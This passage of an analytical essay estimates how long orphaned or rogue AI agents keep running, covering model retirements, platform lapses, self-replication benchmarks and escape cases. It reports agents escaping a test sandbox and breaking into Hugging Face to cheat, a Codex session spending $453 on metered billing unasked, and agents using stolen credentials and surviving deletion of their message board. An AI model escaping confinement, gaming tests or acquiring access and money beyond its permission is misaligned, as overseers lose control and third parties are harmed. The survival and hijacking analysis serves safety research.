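In June 2026 a government order removed two models without notice. The US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from supplying Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its newest and most advanced models, to any foreign national (Fortune, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, and the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls (quoted in Willison, 2026), and access returned the next day.

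Although a deliberate withdrawal does not measure passive lifespan, it does test the premise that a lapse stops the agent, since software all over the world lost the same model at once. The result depended on what stood between the software and the model:

- Amazon's cloud service revoked access for all users in all regions, according to the notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Other Claude models stayed available there.
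- GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, and also kept the other Claude models.
- Netlify, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that passes requests on to AI models. Requests for Fable 5 through it failed, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). Netlify marked the incident as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before the model came back.
- Cosmic, a content-management platform, moved every agent that used Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. Spiro (2026), in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, reports that the agents kept running with no downtime and that customers did not have to do anything.

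The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that sessions already under way failed, while new requests fell back to Opus 4.8. These accounts come mostly from companies describing their own services, and Spiro was also advertising Cosmic, so they show that automatic switching is possible but not how many agents benefited from it.

Cosmic did not move the agents back when Fable 5 returned. They stay on Opus 4.8 until somebody changes the setting, so an orphaned Cosmic agent would still be using it. Anthropic has said it will not retire Opus 4.8 before 28 May 2027.

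Even an agent with no fallback might have recovered. A summariser that ran every Monday and called Fable 5 directly would have failed on 15, 22 and 29 June, then worked again on 6 July if its scheduler had kept running it. Temporary loss of a model stops an agent permanently only if the program stops retrying or something else it depends on lapses in the meantime. Retirement is normally permanent, although Anthropic preserves the weights of its retired models and hopes to make the models publicly available again one day.

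### Why copies lose a model together

If BobClaw, the agent that copied itself, had spread to a thousand servers under a hundred accounts, and every copy had called Claude Opus 4.1 through Anthropic's own API, all thousand would have lost access to the model on 5 August 2026, even if their keys were still valid. A shared retirement date therefore affects any estimate of how long a population of agents will last.

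A model's retirement date can differ between services. Amazon Bedrock sets its own retirement schedule for Claude models, as does Google for the version of Google Cloud's Claude service that it manages. DigitalOcean, which resells models, may adjust its dates to match those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Dates can also differ between one company's services. A user in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* found a retirement date of 20 October 2026 for that model on Google's enterprise platform but no date on the Gemini API. Copies of an agent spread across several services would therefore stop working at different times.

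Providers can restrict access to a model before they retire it. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them. An orphaned agent running on one of those customers' accounts would keep its access, but a copy that opened a new account would not get any.

A routing service makes model retirement even less of a limit on an agent's lifespan. It forwards the agent's request to one of several models, often from different companies, and can try another if the first fails. The agent then depends on its account with the router instead of on any single model. A scaffold can do the same with its own list of fallback models, as long as it holds a working key for each provider. An intermediary keeps the agent running after a model is retired only if somebody has set up a fallback, as Netlify's failed requests showed.

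### The cost of moving to open weights

A provider can stop hosting an open-weight model but can't recall the copies people have downloaded, and governments have so far done little to restrict them. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the White House left open models, including Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, out of its voluntary framework for advanced AI. After the June withdrawal, the Chinese company MiniMax advertised its open-weight M3 model as one that nobody could switch off centrally.

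The remaining barrier is the cost of the hardware. Nvidia's H200, a processor for data centres, has 141 GB of memory, so the 1 TB model described earlier, with its 500 billion parameters, needs eight of them. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour for each processor, running all eight continuously for a month of 730 hours costs:

$$8 \times \$3 \times 730 = \$17{,}520$$

Compressing the model to half a byte per parameter shrinks it to 250 GB, usually with some loss of quality. It then just fits on two processors, which cost $4,380 a month. Either figure is hundreds of times the $6 that the summariser's server costs, so if a forgotten card were covering it, someone in accounts would probably question the charge before long.

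The cost is much lower for an agent that works only occasionally. If the summariser could finish its weekly job in an hour, including the time to load the model, renting the two processors it needs would cost about $6 a week. The agent would also need an account with a company that rents processors by the hour and a program to start and stop the machine, so it would depend on a cloud company instead of a model provider.

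Smaller models avoid most of this expense. In November 2026 Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop. At half a byte per parameter it needs about 13.5 GB, which is too much for the $6 server but not for a good personal computer. A model of that size may well be enough to summarise a team's mail, so an orphaned agent on an office machine could run without any model provider. A rogue agent that has to earn money, find new servers and avoid detection probably needs a much more capable model, so the monthly bill for processors is still a serious obstacle for it.

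## Platform updates and the survival of abandoned software

An agent that runs its own open-weight model on an office computer doesn't depend on a model provider, but it still depends on an operating system, a programming language and libraries. Their suppliers maintain each version for a few years and announce its *end of support*, the date after which they no longer fix it, well in advance. That date usually doesn't stop the agent, because the software may go on running for years afterwards.

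The risk of attack grows after support ends, because the supplier will probably not fix newly discovered security flaws. An intruder could use one to wipe the machine and end the agent, but an intruder who wants the machine's passwords or computing power has good reason to leave everything running.

### What happens to old deployments

An operating system usually keeps working after its support ends. AWS's *Lambda Event Function runtimes* gives 30 June 2026 as the end of life of Amazon Linux 2, an operating system for servers. After that date, a server with that system no longer gets routine fixes, but it still starts up and runs programs, and its owner can still change anything on it.

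Managed Kubernetes services impose updates more forcefully. Kubernetes is software for running programs across a group of machines, called a cluster, and EKS is Amazon's managed version. When a Kubernetes version runs out of extended support, Amazon moves the cluster's control software to a newer version, whether or not the customer has prepared. Programs that are already running normally survive the change, but a program that calls a Kubernetes interface missing from the new version will fail. This can affect an agent that starts its own jobs on the cluster, because it does so by calling Kubernetes interfaces.

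On a serverless platform, the customer supplies only a program and the cloud company runs it on request. Suppose the engineer had put the weekly summariser on AWS Lambda, Amazon's serverless platform, and written it in Python 3.9. The program would rely on a *runtime*, Amazon's package of the language, its libraries and an operating system. AWS's current schedule for that runtime is:

- On 15 December 2025, AWS deprecated it. Security fixes may stop, and customers get no technical support.
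- From 29 July 2027, nobody can create a new program on it.
- From 31 August 2027, nobody can change an existing program on it, except to move the program to a supported runtime.

AWS's schedule for Lambda sets no date on which old programs stop running. AWS tells customers, "You can continue to invoke your functions indefinitely", although it warns that an expired certificate or another fault could still stop an old one. Old Lambda programs are therefore frozen but still run, and AWS has repeatedly postponed the freeze. BioTeam's *Your old AWS ParallelCluster stacks will NOT break in 2026* records three earlier dates for the block on new Python 3.9 programs, the first of which was 15 January 2026. The current date is 18 months after that. AWS attributes the delays to customer feedback, but it also has little reason to hurry while it still collects fees for old software.

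A freeze on creating or changing programs on a deprecated runtime has little effect on an orphaned agent, because nobody is trying to change it. The freeze matters more to an agent that copies itself or rewrites its own code, since it would first have to switch to a newer runtime. AWS automatically updates supported runtimes, including some of the libraries that programs use, and these updates occasionally break something. They may stop after deprecation, which would remove one cause of failure.

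Somebody other than the owner may also update the software. On one client's cluster, BioTeam found that an administrator had moved two small Lambda programs from Python 3.9 to Python 3.14, thirty seconds apart, almost certainly in response to AWS's deprecation notice. The cluster software that had created the programs still specified Python 3.9, so its next update would restore the old version. Until then, AWS's warnings about the programs stopped. Someone clearing warnings could extend an orphaned agent's life in the same way without knowing what the program did, and the agent would be harder to find without the warnings.

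### Events that do stop software

Several events on a platform can stop a program that end of support leaves running:

- A forced upgrade stops a program that relies on something the new version lacks.
- Cloud companies retire physical machines that are old or failing. If the provider restarts the agent's virtual server on another machine, the agent resumes only if the engineer set it to start up with the server. An agent on an office computer ends when somebody replaces the computer.
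- A certificate can expire. Before a program opens a secure connection, it checks the other side's certificate against a stored list of root certificates, which belong to the authorities it trusts. On an unsupported machine, nobody refreshes that list. Once the old roots expire, or the services switch to newer ones, the agent can no longer connect to its model.
- A domain name can lapse. Owners register names for a fixed number of years, and if they stop paying, the name no longer leads to their server. Later, anyone can register it.
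- An unpaid bill leads to suspension, as on DigitalOcean, which powers the customer's servers down.

The things an agent depends on expire at very different times. A root certificate may have twenty years left when the engineer sets up the agent, while a payment card rarely has more than a few. A cheap server billed to a working card could well keep running after several models have been retired, and the end of support for its operating system would not shut it down.

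### How an expired certificate stopped the Chromecasts

A Chromecast is a small Google device that plugs into a television and plays what a phone sends it. Each device carries a certificate showing that Google made it. A higher-level certificate, called an intermediate authority, is used to verify the device's certificate. According to Thomson (2025), the intermediate authority for the second-generation Chromecast and the Chromecast Audio expired at 16:44 UTC on 9 March 2025, after ten years. Apps that checked the certificate then refused to connect, although the hardware still worked. *Chromecast chaos* (Cluley, 2025) quotes the message users saw, which said the device was untrusted and suggested "outdated firmware" as the cause.

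According to Google's support forum posts (2025), the company had found the cause by 11 March, began sending out new firmware on 13 March and declared the fault fixed on 17 March. Devices had to be connected to the internet to receive the firmware. Many owners had already tried a factory reset, the standard remedy, and then could not set the device up again. They also needed a new version of the Google Home phone app, which reached everyone on 20 March. PhoneArena's *Is your Chromecast still dead after last week's outage* (2025) reports that the firmware moved the devices to a new certificate authority that expires in 2045.

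The Chromecast outage is good evidence for the premise that a lapse stops the software, since one expiry date disabled two products at once. It is weaker evidence for the premise that renewal needs a person, if that person must be the owner. Google repaired the devices remotely, even though it had decided to discontinue the Chromecast line, and owners only had to wait. The repair worked because the devices could still download firmware while apps refused to cast to them. The forgotten summariser does not update itself, so a similar fix would not reach it.

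One user in the support thread wrote that owners had got reset devices working again by changing the date on the phone that ran the Google Home app. Whatever checks a certificate uses its own clock to decide whether the certificate has expired. An agent that controls its own server could therefore set back the server's clock to keep accepting an expired root certificate, at some risk to its security. It could not change the clock of a service checking the agent's own certificate.

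### The worm that outlived its operators

PlugX is malware that gives an intruder remote control of a Windows computer. In 2020 a hacking group known as Mustang Panda added the ability to spread through USB flash drives, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* describes the group as sponsored by the Chinese government. This version, a worm, copies itself from an infected computer onto any flash drive plugged into it. If a user then opens the disguised file on another computer, the worm installs itself there too. Each infected computer contacts a fixed internet address for commands.

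Aimé and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*, describe how their employer, the French security company Sekoia, acquired that address for $7 in September 2023, when it was no longer in use, and put a server there to record incoming requests. The server received about 1,000 requests a second. Over the next six months, more than 2.5 million internet addresses in over 170 countries contacted it, 90,000 to 100,000 of them each day.

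The larger figure counts addresses, although TechRadar's *Millions of devices still connect to this dangerous malware* treats it as a count of machines. A home computer may get a new address every few days, and an office full of computers may share one. The daily figure is a better guide to the size of the infection, though it misses any computer that was off that day. One of the worm's files is dated 7 July 2020, so this version was more than three years old when Sekoia took over the address of the operators' server. Aimé and Meslay could not say for certain when that server had gone offline. The worm survived without commands from anyone for at least the six months of measurement.

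PlugX kept spreading after it lost its control address because it needed the address only to receive new commands. It could copy itself to flash drives without a connection. SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* quotes Sekoia's warning that anyone who took over the server could send arbitrary commands to the infected computers. The worm did little to verify the server's identity. Half of the encryption key was in the worm's code, where researchers could read it, and the server supplied the other half.

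The same weakness made a remote clean-up possible. PlugX has a built-in command to delete itself, and Sekoia could trigger it by sending every computer the same response. The command did not clean infected flash drives, so a cleaned computer could be reinfected. Sekoia also wrote a program that cleaned the drives, but it worked only while a drive was plugged in, and it rearranged the user's files. The company did not want to alter other people's computers on its own authority, so it offered both methods to national governments.

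Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for Sekoia's records, 22 showed interest in disinfection and ten carried it out, mainly with the simpler command. The campaign sent 59,475 disinfection payloads to 5,539 addresses, about eleven each, possibly because several computers shared an address or some became infected again. In the United States, the FBI obtained nine warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025, and deleted the worm from about 4,258 computers and networks. Even if the 5,539 addresses and the 4,258 computers and networks do not overlap, together they equal only about a tenth of the number of addresses that had contacted Sekoia each day.

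Germany did not use the command. According to heise online's *Botnet Plug-X*, the federal police said they lacked the legal powers. The federal office for information security was sending warnings to internet providers to pass on to their customers, a method it knew led to very low clean-up rates. In January 2025 the office described the number of people affected in Germany as very low. An orphaned program can therefore keep running after someone discovers a working off switch if nobody has both the authority and a strong enough reason to use it.

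### What happens to a lapsed name

Sekoia rented an internet address, and the security company watchTowr did much the same with domain names and online storage in work it published in 2025. watchTowr began with *web shells*, small programs that hackers leave on a website to return and control it. Many hackers download ready-made web shells, some of which contain a second backdoor hidden by their author. When someone opens such a shell, it tries to load an image from the author's domain. The request reveals the shell's location, and one shell also sends its password.

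Some web shell authors had let the domains their backdoors reported to lapse. watchTowr's *Backdooring Your Backdoors* describes how its researchers collected old web shells, extracted the domain names and registered more than 40 of them for about $20 each. More than 4,000 live backdoors then reported to watchTowr's server, including some on government systems in Bangladesh, China and Nigeria, among them those of Nigeria's Federal High Court. watchTowr recorded the requests and sent back only an error, but it could have used the locations and passwords in them to enter the sites.

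In the most common shell, which accounted for over 3,900 of the compromised sites, the request came from the browser of whoever opened the shell, so the count is not quite evidence of 4,000 programs running by themselves. The people still opening those shells were probably attackers, though watchTowr says some may have been site administrators. A web shell does nothing until somebody opens it, and it survives because the website's owner pays for the server. It resembles the dormant agents in companies' systems that would still start if an outsider sent them a request.

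For its other project, watchTowr looked at Amazon S3, a service that stores files in named spaces called buckets. If a customer deletes a bucket, someone else can claim the name, and old programs that look there for files will get whatever the new owner supplies. watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later* reports that the company registered about 150 abandoned names for a little over $400 in total. In two months, the buckets received more than 8 million requests for software updates, programs, complete virtual machines and other files. The requests came from government and military networks, banks and large companies.

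Some of this software had been out of date for years. Houseparty, a social network, closed in 2021, yet almost 3,000 internet addresses still requested files from its old storage bucket, including update checks by installed copies of the app. The developers of Emscripten, a programming tool, removed their old bucket from its documentation in March 2015, but requests for the installer were still arriving more than nine years later.

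The danger depended on what the old program checked. An antivirus company had abandoned a bucket that its Linux customers' machines still contacted for updates. A new owner of the bucket could not have supplied a false update, because the standard Linux update tools accept only files with a valid cryptographic signature. Houseparty's updater also checked that each update came from the app's original developer, but the file that listed the updates had no signature, so a new owner could have displayed a false notice telling users to download a fresh copy from somewhere else. Other programs, including some that set up virtual machines, ran whatever they downloaded.

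The case most like an agent involved appliances that let staff connect to a company's network from outside. Each time a customer's system created a new appliance of one brand, the appliance seemed to request its configuration from an abandoned storage bucket. Whoever owned the bucket could have controlled how these appliances worked, much as an agent's instruction files determine what it does.

watchTowr handed the domains to the Shadowserver Foundation and most of the buckets to Amazon, so that nobody else could claim them. Other names still change hands. AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets* (2026) announced a way to reserve bucket names for one customer's account. But the feature is optional, and AWS confirms that an ordinary deleted name returns to the global pool, where another account could claim it. As for domains, ThaiCERT's *Threat Actors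 Found Buying Expired Domains to Use as Infrastructure for Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that previously used names made up 20% of new registrations in the first half of 2026, or about 65,000 a day. Most of the buyers may be harmless, but some want a name that security filters already trust.

### Agents compared with older software

Whether a lapse stopped these programs depended on what they needed from outside to do their ordinary work.

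| Software | What its work required | What lapsed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlugX worm | Windows computers and flash drives | The address that sent commands | Kept spreading; a new owner could command it |
| Second-generation Chromecast | Apps that accepted its certificate | The authority behind the certificate | Stopped until Google updated it |
| Web shells | A website that somebody kept online | The author's domain | Kept working; a new owner learned where they were |
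| Houseparty app | The company's social network | The network, and later the storage bucket | Useless, but still checked for updates |
| Program on an old Lambda runtime | An AWS account in good standing | Support for the runtime | Keeps running; later, nobody can edit it |

These examples probably make abandoned software look more durable than it is, because Sekoia and watchTowr found programs by the requests they were still sending, which would miss any that had stopped running. The examples do show that software can keep running for years after a lapse, so the second premise holds only for things the program cannot work without.

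An agent with a hosted model can do nothing once the model is gone, because it needs the model at every step. This makes it more like a Chromecast than a worm such as PlugX, which carries all its instructions in its own code. Like the Houseparty app, the agent's scaffold may keep running. It would start every Monday, send a request and record an error. Anyone who broke into the server could still find the mailbox token and the repository key.

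An agent that runs its own model is closer to PlugX, because it can act without a response from any outside service. But it needs far more memory and processing power than a worm, so it would have trouble running unnoticed on thousands of ordinary computers. The forgotten agent on one office machine doesn't have this problem and could keep working until somebody replaced the machine.

Agents are more likely to share abandoned software's vulnerability to takeover than its ability to survive. Sekoia had to work out PlugX's commands and encryption to control it. But an agent reads ordinary language, so the new owner of a web page it consults could write instructions there, and the model might follow them. Signed updates don't protect against this, because the agent reads the page rather than installing it. A lapsed company domain could be worse, because its new owner could receive password-reset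 emails for accounts that staff had opened with their work addresses, perhaps including the account that pays for the agent's server.

An attacker would gain the most control by taking over the address the agent uses to reach its model. The large providers are unlikely to let their domains lapse, but some companies send their agents' requests through a gateway on their own domain. Suppose such a company changes its name, shuts down the gateway and lets the old domain expire, while the weekly summariser keeps trying to reach it. The agent has stopped working, consistent with the second premise. Then a stranger registers the domain, obtains a valid certificate and starts answering. The agent's next request gives the stranger the gateway key and the contents of any mail the agent has just read. The stranger can reply in place of the model and choose any action the scaffold allows, including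 changes to the team's code. If the stranger also connects a real model, the agent will resume sending its Monday summaries.

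## Whether agents can renew their own access

A lapse ends an agent only if nothing puts it right. The third premise of the lifespan argument is that an agent can't do this without a person. Whether that is true depends on which of four jobs the renewal involves. Each is usually harder than the one before:

1. Running an automatic refresh. The weekly summariser's software exchanges its refresh token for a new access token.
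2. Repairing code after an API change. A service renames a field or withdraws a model, and the scaffold has to change to match.
3. Opening a replacement account. DigitalOcean closes the unpaid account and deletes the server, so the agent needs another host.
4. Passing a check meant for a person. The new host wants a code sent to a phone, or a photo of an identity document.

An orphaned agent refreshes tokens as reliably as ordinary programs, which do it routinely without any intelligence, so the premise is wrong about the first job. The other three jobs take skill, and agents are much better at some than at others.

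### Repairing code after a change

*Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026), the most demanding recent test, measures whether agents can upgrade libraries, the ready-made code that programs rely on. It uses 203 real cases in which a new version of a library broke a program and a developer had to rewrite part of it. Each agent received the old program, an instruction to upgrade the library and an hour to work. Hidden tests then checked whether the upgraded program behaved correctly.

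The best combination of model and scaffold, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, passed 100 of the 203 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 88 at best and Gemini 3.5 Flash 57. On 65 tasks, all ten combinations failed.

The most common fault, found in over a third of the failed runs, was an incomplete repair. In one task, a library for the code-hosting service GitLab had switched to a larger type of number for its identifiers. Two agents made the change in one part of the program but left another part converting the numbers back. In another task, the fourth version of OpenAI's library had changed how a program connects to a model and asks for a reply, so an agent that updated only the line loading the library would have failed. Giving agents short instructions to read the migration notes, update every affected file and test the result raised the best score by 15%, to about 115 tasks.

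Good documentation makes it easier for agents to repair programs after a library upgrade. *DepRepair* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covered 95 upgrades of ten popular libraries, all with release notes or similar records. Given a digest of the relevant changes, GPT-5.5 repaired 89.5% of the programs in a single attempt. By contrast, giving coding agents the raw notes lowered their success by up to 23 percentage points. In 57 of the cases, the developer's repair used a name that appeared nowhere in the old program, so an agent without access to outside documentation would have had to guess it.

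Both sets of tasks leave out upgrades that break nothing, and in both, somebody told the agent what to upgrade. An unsupervised agent has to notice the problem first. A 404 error from a retired model is easy to notice, but wrong dates from a service that reports no error are harder to notice. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites experiments by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values from faulty tools far less often than explicit errors.

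An unsupervised agent's task is easier in other ways. It can see at once whether a request to a live service works, and if the request fails, it can try again later. Between them, the ten combinations that Luo and colleagues tested solved 138 tasks, or 68%, so varied attempts do help. Many API changes also need only a new model name, which is far less work than most of these upgrades.

However, an agent needs a working model to repair anything, so the model is the dependency it is least able to repair after a failure. The model is also the dependency most likely to have a deadline. Changing one line of settings would have kept the summariser that used Claude Sonnet 4 running, but after 15 June it had no model to work that out. It would have had to make the change before the retirement date or have a fallback model already set up.

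An agent that runs its own open-weight model avoids this problem, but it is probably worse at repairs. In *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (2026), models wrote rules for correcting programs after an update. With the more successful of two toolkits, 78.6% of the usable rules from Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a working program, compared with 19.6% from DeepSeek v3.2 and 2.4% from the much smaller Qwen3-30B. Gemini ran in a different scaffold, which may account for part of the gap. The gap is also likely to be temporary, since the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put open models only four to eight months behind closed ones.

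Some repairs need little skill from the agent because an engineer can set them up in advance. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, after changes such as renamed fields and out-of-date examples in its tool descriptions. On one set of 200 tasks, a lightweight software layer that corrected the model's requests raised its accuracy from 58% to 80.5%, with no retraining. An engineer who installed a similar layer to make an agent more reliable would also extend the time it could keep running after people forgot about it.

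### Keeping a personality through a change of model

The summariser can switch to any competent model and still be the same agent for its team's purposes. A rogue agent whose aims depend on a particular personality could lose those aims in the switch. *Persona self-replication experiment*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, tested whether such a personality could survive a change of model. It used an "awakened" persona, a prompt from Reddit that tells the model its purpose is "becoming" rather than serving users.

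The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on conversations that made it receptive to the persona.
2. The persona, running on this model, discussed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 what a successor should preserve.
3. The two models used the resulting description to generate 50 sample conversations.
4. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on those conversations and did the same with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model.

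The original persona then saw 50 pairs of answers, each with one of its own and one from a copy, and had to pick its own. It chose correctly 58% of the time against the GPT-4o copy and 52% against the Llama copy, where guessing would give 50%, so it could not reliably tell them apart.

However, both copies had the persona's prompt when they answered, and plain GPT-4o with the same prompt and no extra training was even more convincing, with the original mistaking the plain model's answer for its own in 39 of 50 cases. The prompt may therefore explain most of the resemblance, and this test cannot show that the fine-tuning was necessary.

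A second test, without the prompt, gives better evidence that the training had some effect. The models rated seven descriptions of themselves from −2 to +2. The rating for the awakened persona minus the average of the other six rose from −1.08 in plain GPT-4o to +1.38 in the copy, but only from +0.25 to +0.42 in Llama.

The experiment suggests that a personality can survive the loss of its model, but not that an agent could arrange the move alone, because people supplied the fine-tuning service, the helper model and the accounts. Once OpenAI retires this version of GPT-4o in January 2027, only the Llama copy could still be running.

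### Replacement accounts and identity checks

AISI began measuring the third and fourth jobs in April 2025 with *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues. *RepliBench* divided self-replication into 86 tasks in 20 families, which covered four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, copying an agent onto new machines, obtaining money and computing power, and keeping access for a long time. Where possible, the tests used simulated banks, cloud companies and other services.

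The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. Ten attempts is a reasonable allowance for an agent that can keep trying, but generous if a company blocks applicants after the second failure.

Models looked capable of opening a cloud account. According to AISI's *RepliBench* announcement, they were good at navigating cloud companies' websites, renting servers of a suitable size and making cryptocurrency payments. One task was to sign up for AWS, including simulated verification by email and text message.

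Every model failed the simulated "Know Your Customer" check, which banks and payment companies use to verify identity. It asked for a selfie and a matching identity document, and the models' forgeries were crude. AISI expected scores to improve substantially because better image generators had come out since the tests, so the 2025 result is weak evidence that such checks would stop an agent now. The models also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, and a person willing to do that might also complete an identity check for the agent.

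The other weak point was setting up a copy that would keep running. An agent can rent a server in a single session, but a lasting deployment has to restart after failures, keep its credentials and pay its bills without supervision.

AISI later reported scores on 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 had succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The models were still best at obtaining computing power and money, and still had trouble copying themselves onto new machines and keeping their access. AISI concluded that they were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions and had no evidence of any model trying to do so spontaneously. Those scores are now more than a year old, and current models are well ahead of the ones tested.

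An orphaned agent may never face an identity check, because the engineer or company that opened its account already passed one, and the agent can use that account for years if it stays in good standing. A rogue agent that needs new accounts must pass the check itself or find a host that doesn't require one. *Personality Self-Replicators*, the essay that introduced BobClaw, mentions one possible host, Moltbunker, which promised a network where agents could run copies of themselves without central gatekeepers. eggsyntax thought Moltbunker was probably a cryptocurrency scam but that a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year.

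### Six agents that tried to pay their own way

Real services were harder for agents than simulated ones. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents built on OpenClaw that ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026. The agents had no assigned task. Each paid for its model from a budget and counted as dead if the budget ran out, so the aim was to stay alive. Five used hosted models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and the sixth used a local open-weight model.

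People did much of the renewal. Masumori and colleagues created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents asked for. They explain that sign-up forms, phone verification, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out programs) and unreliable logins are all designed for human users. An agent could not obtain an identity or a wallet by itself. In RepliBench, however, models handled a simulated sign-up well. The results probably differ because real companies work hard to detect programs that pose as customers.

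Money was the other obstacle. The starting balance of $600 ran out before any agent earned enough to keep going. The researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day from 9 May. Around the 85th day, an agent called sami sold a collection of its essays for $5, the first income any of the six agents had earned on its own.

The agents adapted in other ways. When frequent wake-ups were using up its budget, sami rewrote its identity file so that each new session could pick up where the last had stopped, but the researchers were the ones who lengthened the interval between wake-ups. The group also devised a procedure for moving an agent whose server had died. The other agents would first have to agree that the server was gone, and then an encrypted copy could start elsewhere. Another agent, liv, received an API key in an unsolicited email and used it before checking who had sent it. Using a found credential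 can keep an agent running, but it can also put the agent under a stranger's control.

OpenLife was not a controlled experiment. The researchers kept altering the software as it ran and did not use the strongest models available at the time, so the study cannot show how soon the agents would have stopped without help. But Masumori and colleagues noticed that a model that competently solved assigned problems was much weaker at finding and solving the problems that mattered to its own survival. Benchmarks would miss this weakness. Every task in RepliBench comes with instructions, so its scores may well overstate how long an agent would last by itself.

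### Why most orphaned agents do not try

The forgotten summariser could perhaps repair its own settings, but it has no instruction to do so. OpenClaw's standard instructions at the time of OpenLife described the agent as a personal assistant with "no independent goals" and told it not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. A default installation keeps these instructions. Masumori and colleagues removed them in late April, and their agents' self-initiated activity then rose steeply, although other changes around the same time may have contributed.

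If the notice of Claude Sonnet 4's retirement had reached the mailbox that the summariser read, the agent might have listed it among routine items in the next Monday's summary. The agent would still have stopped working on the retirement date unless a colleague had acted on the notice.

An unfinished task can give an agent a reason to renew its own access. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes giving a large batch of images and videos to ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in July 2026. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription, and each had instructions to keep working until its batch was complete. When one session reached the subscription's limit, it moved the work to OpenAI's metered service, which charges for each use, and spent $453 in a day. The user had forbidden some other ways of working but hadn't thought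 to rule out this one, and had expected the agent to ask before spending money.

This is one user's account, but it shows how an agent can renew its access without wanting to survive. The session had a job to finish and a second way to pay for it. An orphaned agent with a similar instruction and access to a company card might do the same every month. The summariser is less likely to do so, because its task is small and ends each Monday.

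For orphaned agents, the third premise fails for automatic refresh but mostly holds for new accounts and identity checks. Whether it holds for code repair depends on the agent's instructions and permissions. A coding agent whose job includes keeping a repository working, and whose own scaffold is in that repository, could repair itself as part of its normal work, and the team would probably approve.

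### What rogue agents did in July 2026

Rogue agents have a reason to look for new access, and the best-documented case of agents doing so is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills in an isolated environment, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. Agents escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for information that would help them cheat on the test (OpenAI, 2026).

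The agents kept their access for only a few days. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack from 9 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which draws on the agents' own records, dates its start to 11 July. Either way, the episode was too short to show whether such agents could last for months, and they were not trying to.

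The Hugging Face incident does show how a rogue agent can avoid opening accounts by using other people's. The agents took credentials from Hugging Face's systems and used them to gain further access. OpenAI also found that they had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. The accounts' owners had already completed the sign-up forms and identity checks, so the agents didn't have to. Such credentials are plentiful because most leaked keys still work years later, as GitGuardian found. Forgotten keys that stay valid therefore help rogue agents keep their existing access and replace any they lose.

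An accident at OpenAI came close to testing how routine maintenance affects such agents. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, the agents had been leaving messages for one another inside OpenAI's systems for some time before the break-in. Researchers fixing a server outage accidentally deleted the messages, unaware that the agents had a message board. The agents set up a replacement within two days, although the same change might have ended an orphaned agent's work.

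The attack ended because Hugging Face shut the agents out and many of their runs at OpenAI stopped, not because their credentials expired. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, removed their footholds, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and rotated the credentials. The runs that stopped did so on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. The agents had found their own credentials, storage and means of communication, but OpenAI was still running the models and starting new agents, so the agents never had to obtain or pay for a model.

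AISI considered agents unlikely to gain and keep access in real conditions. That view now looks out of date for gaining access, but July's events don't show whether agents can keep it for months without a sponsor.

An agent that lost its access to a model could keep running for a while on a stolen key. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes a theft from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The thief, who as far as anyone knows was not an AI agent, used the key for three weeks. METR's researchers use models so heavily that the extra traffic did not stand out, and METR had no way to cap spending on keys with free credit. METR ended the misuse by revoking access and replacing the credentials.

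If a stolen key typically lasted three weeks, a rogue agent would need about 17 of them a year to stay connected to a hosted model. An agent that spent a few dollars a week could probably keep each key for much longer, since few owners would notice the charge.

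## Calculating how long an agent will last

An unsupervised agent stops working the first time a dependency it needs lapses and it cannot fix the problem. How long it lasts depends on how often its dependencies lapse and how often renewal succeeds. The calculation is easiest when the date of every lapse is known in advance.

### Fixed dates

If each dependency ends on a fixed date and nobody renews any of them, the agent stops at the earliest date:

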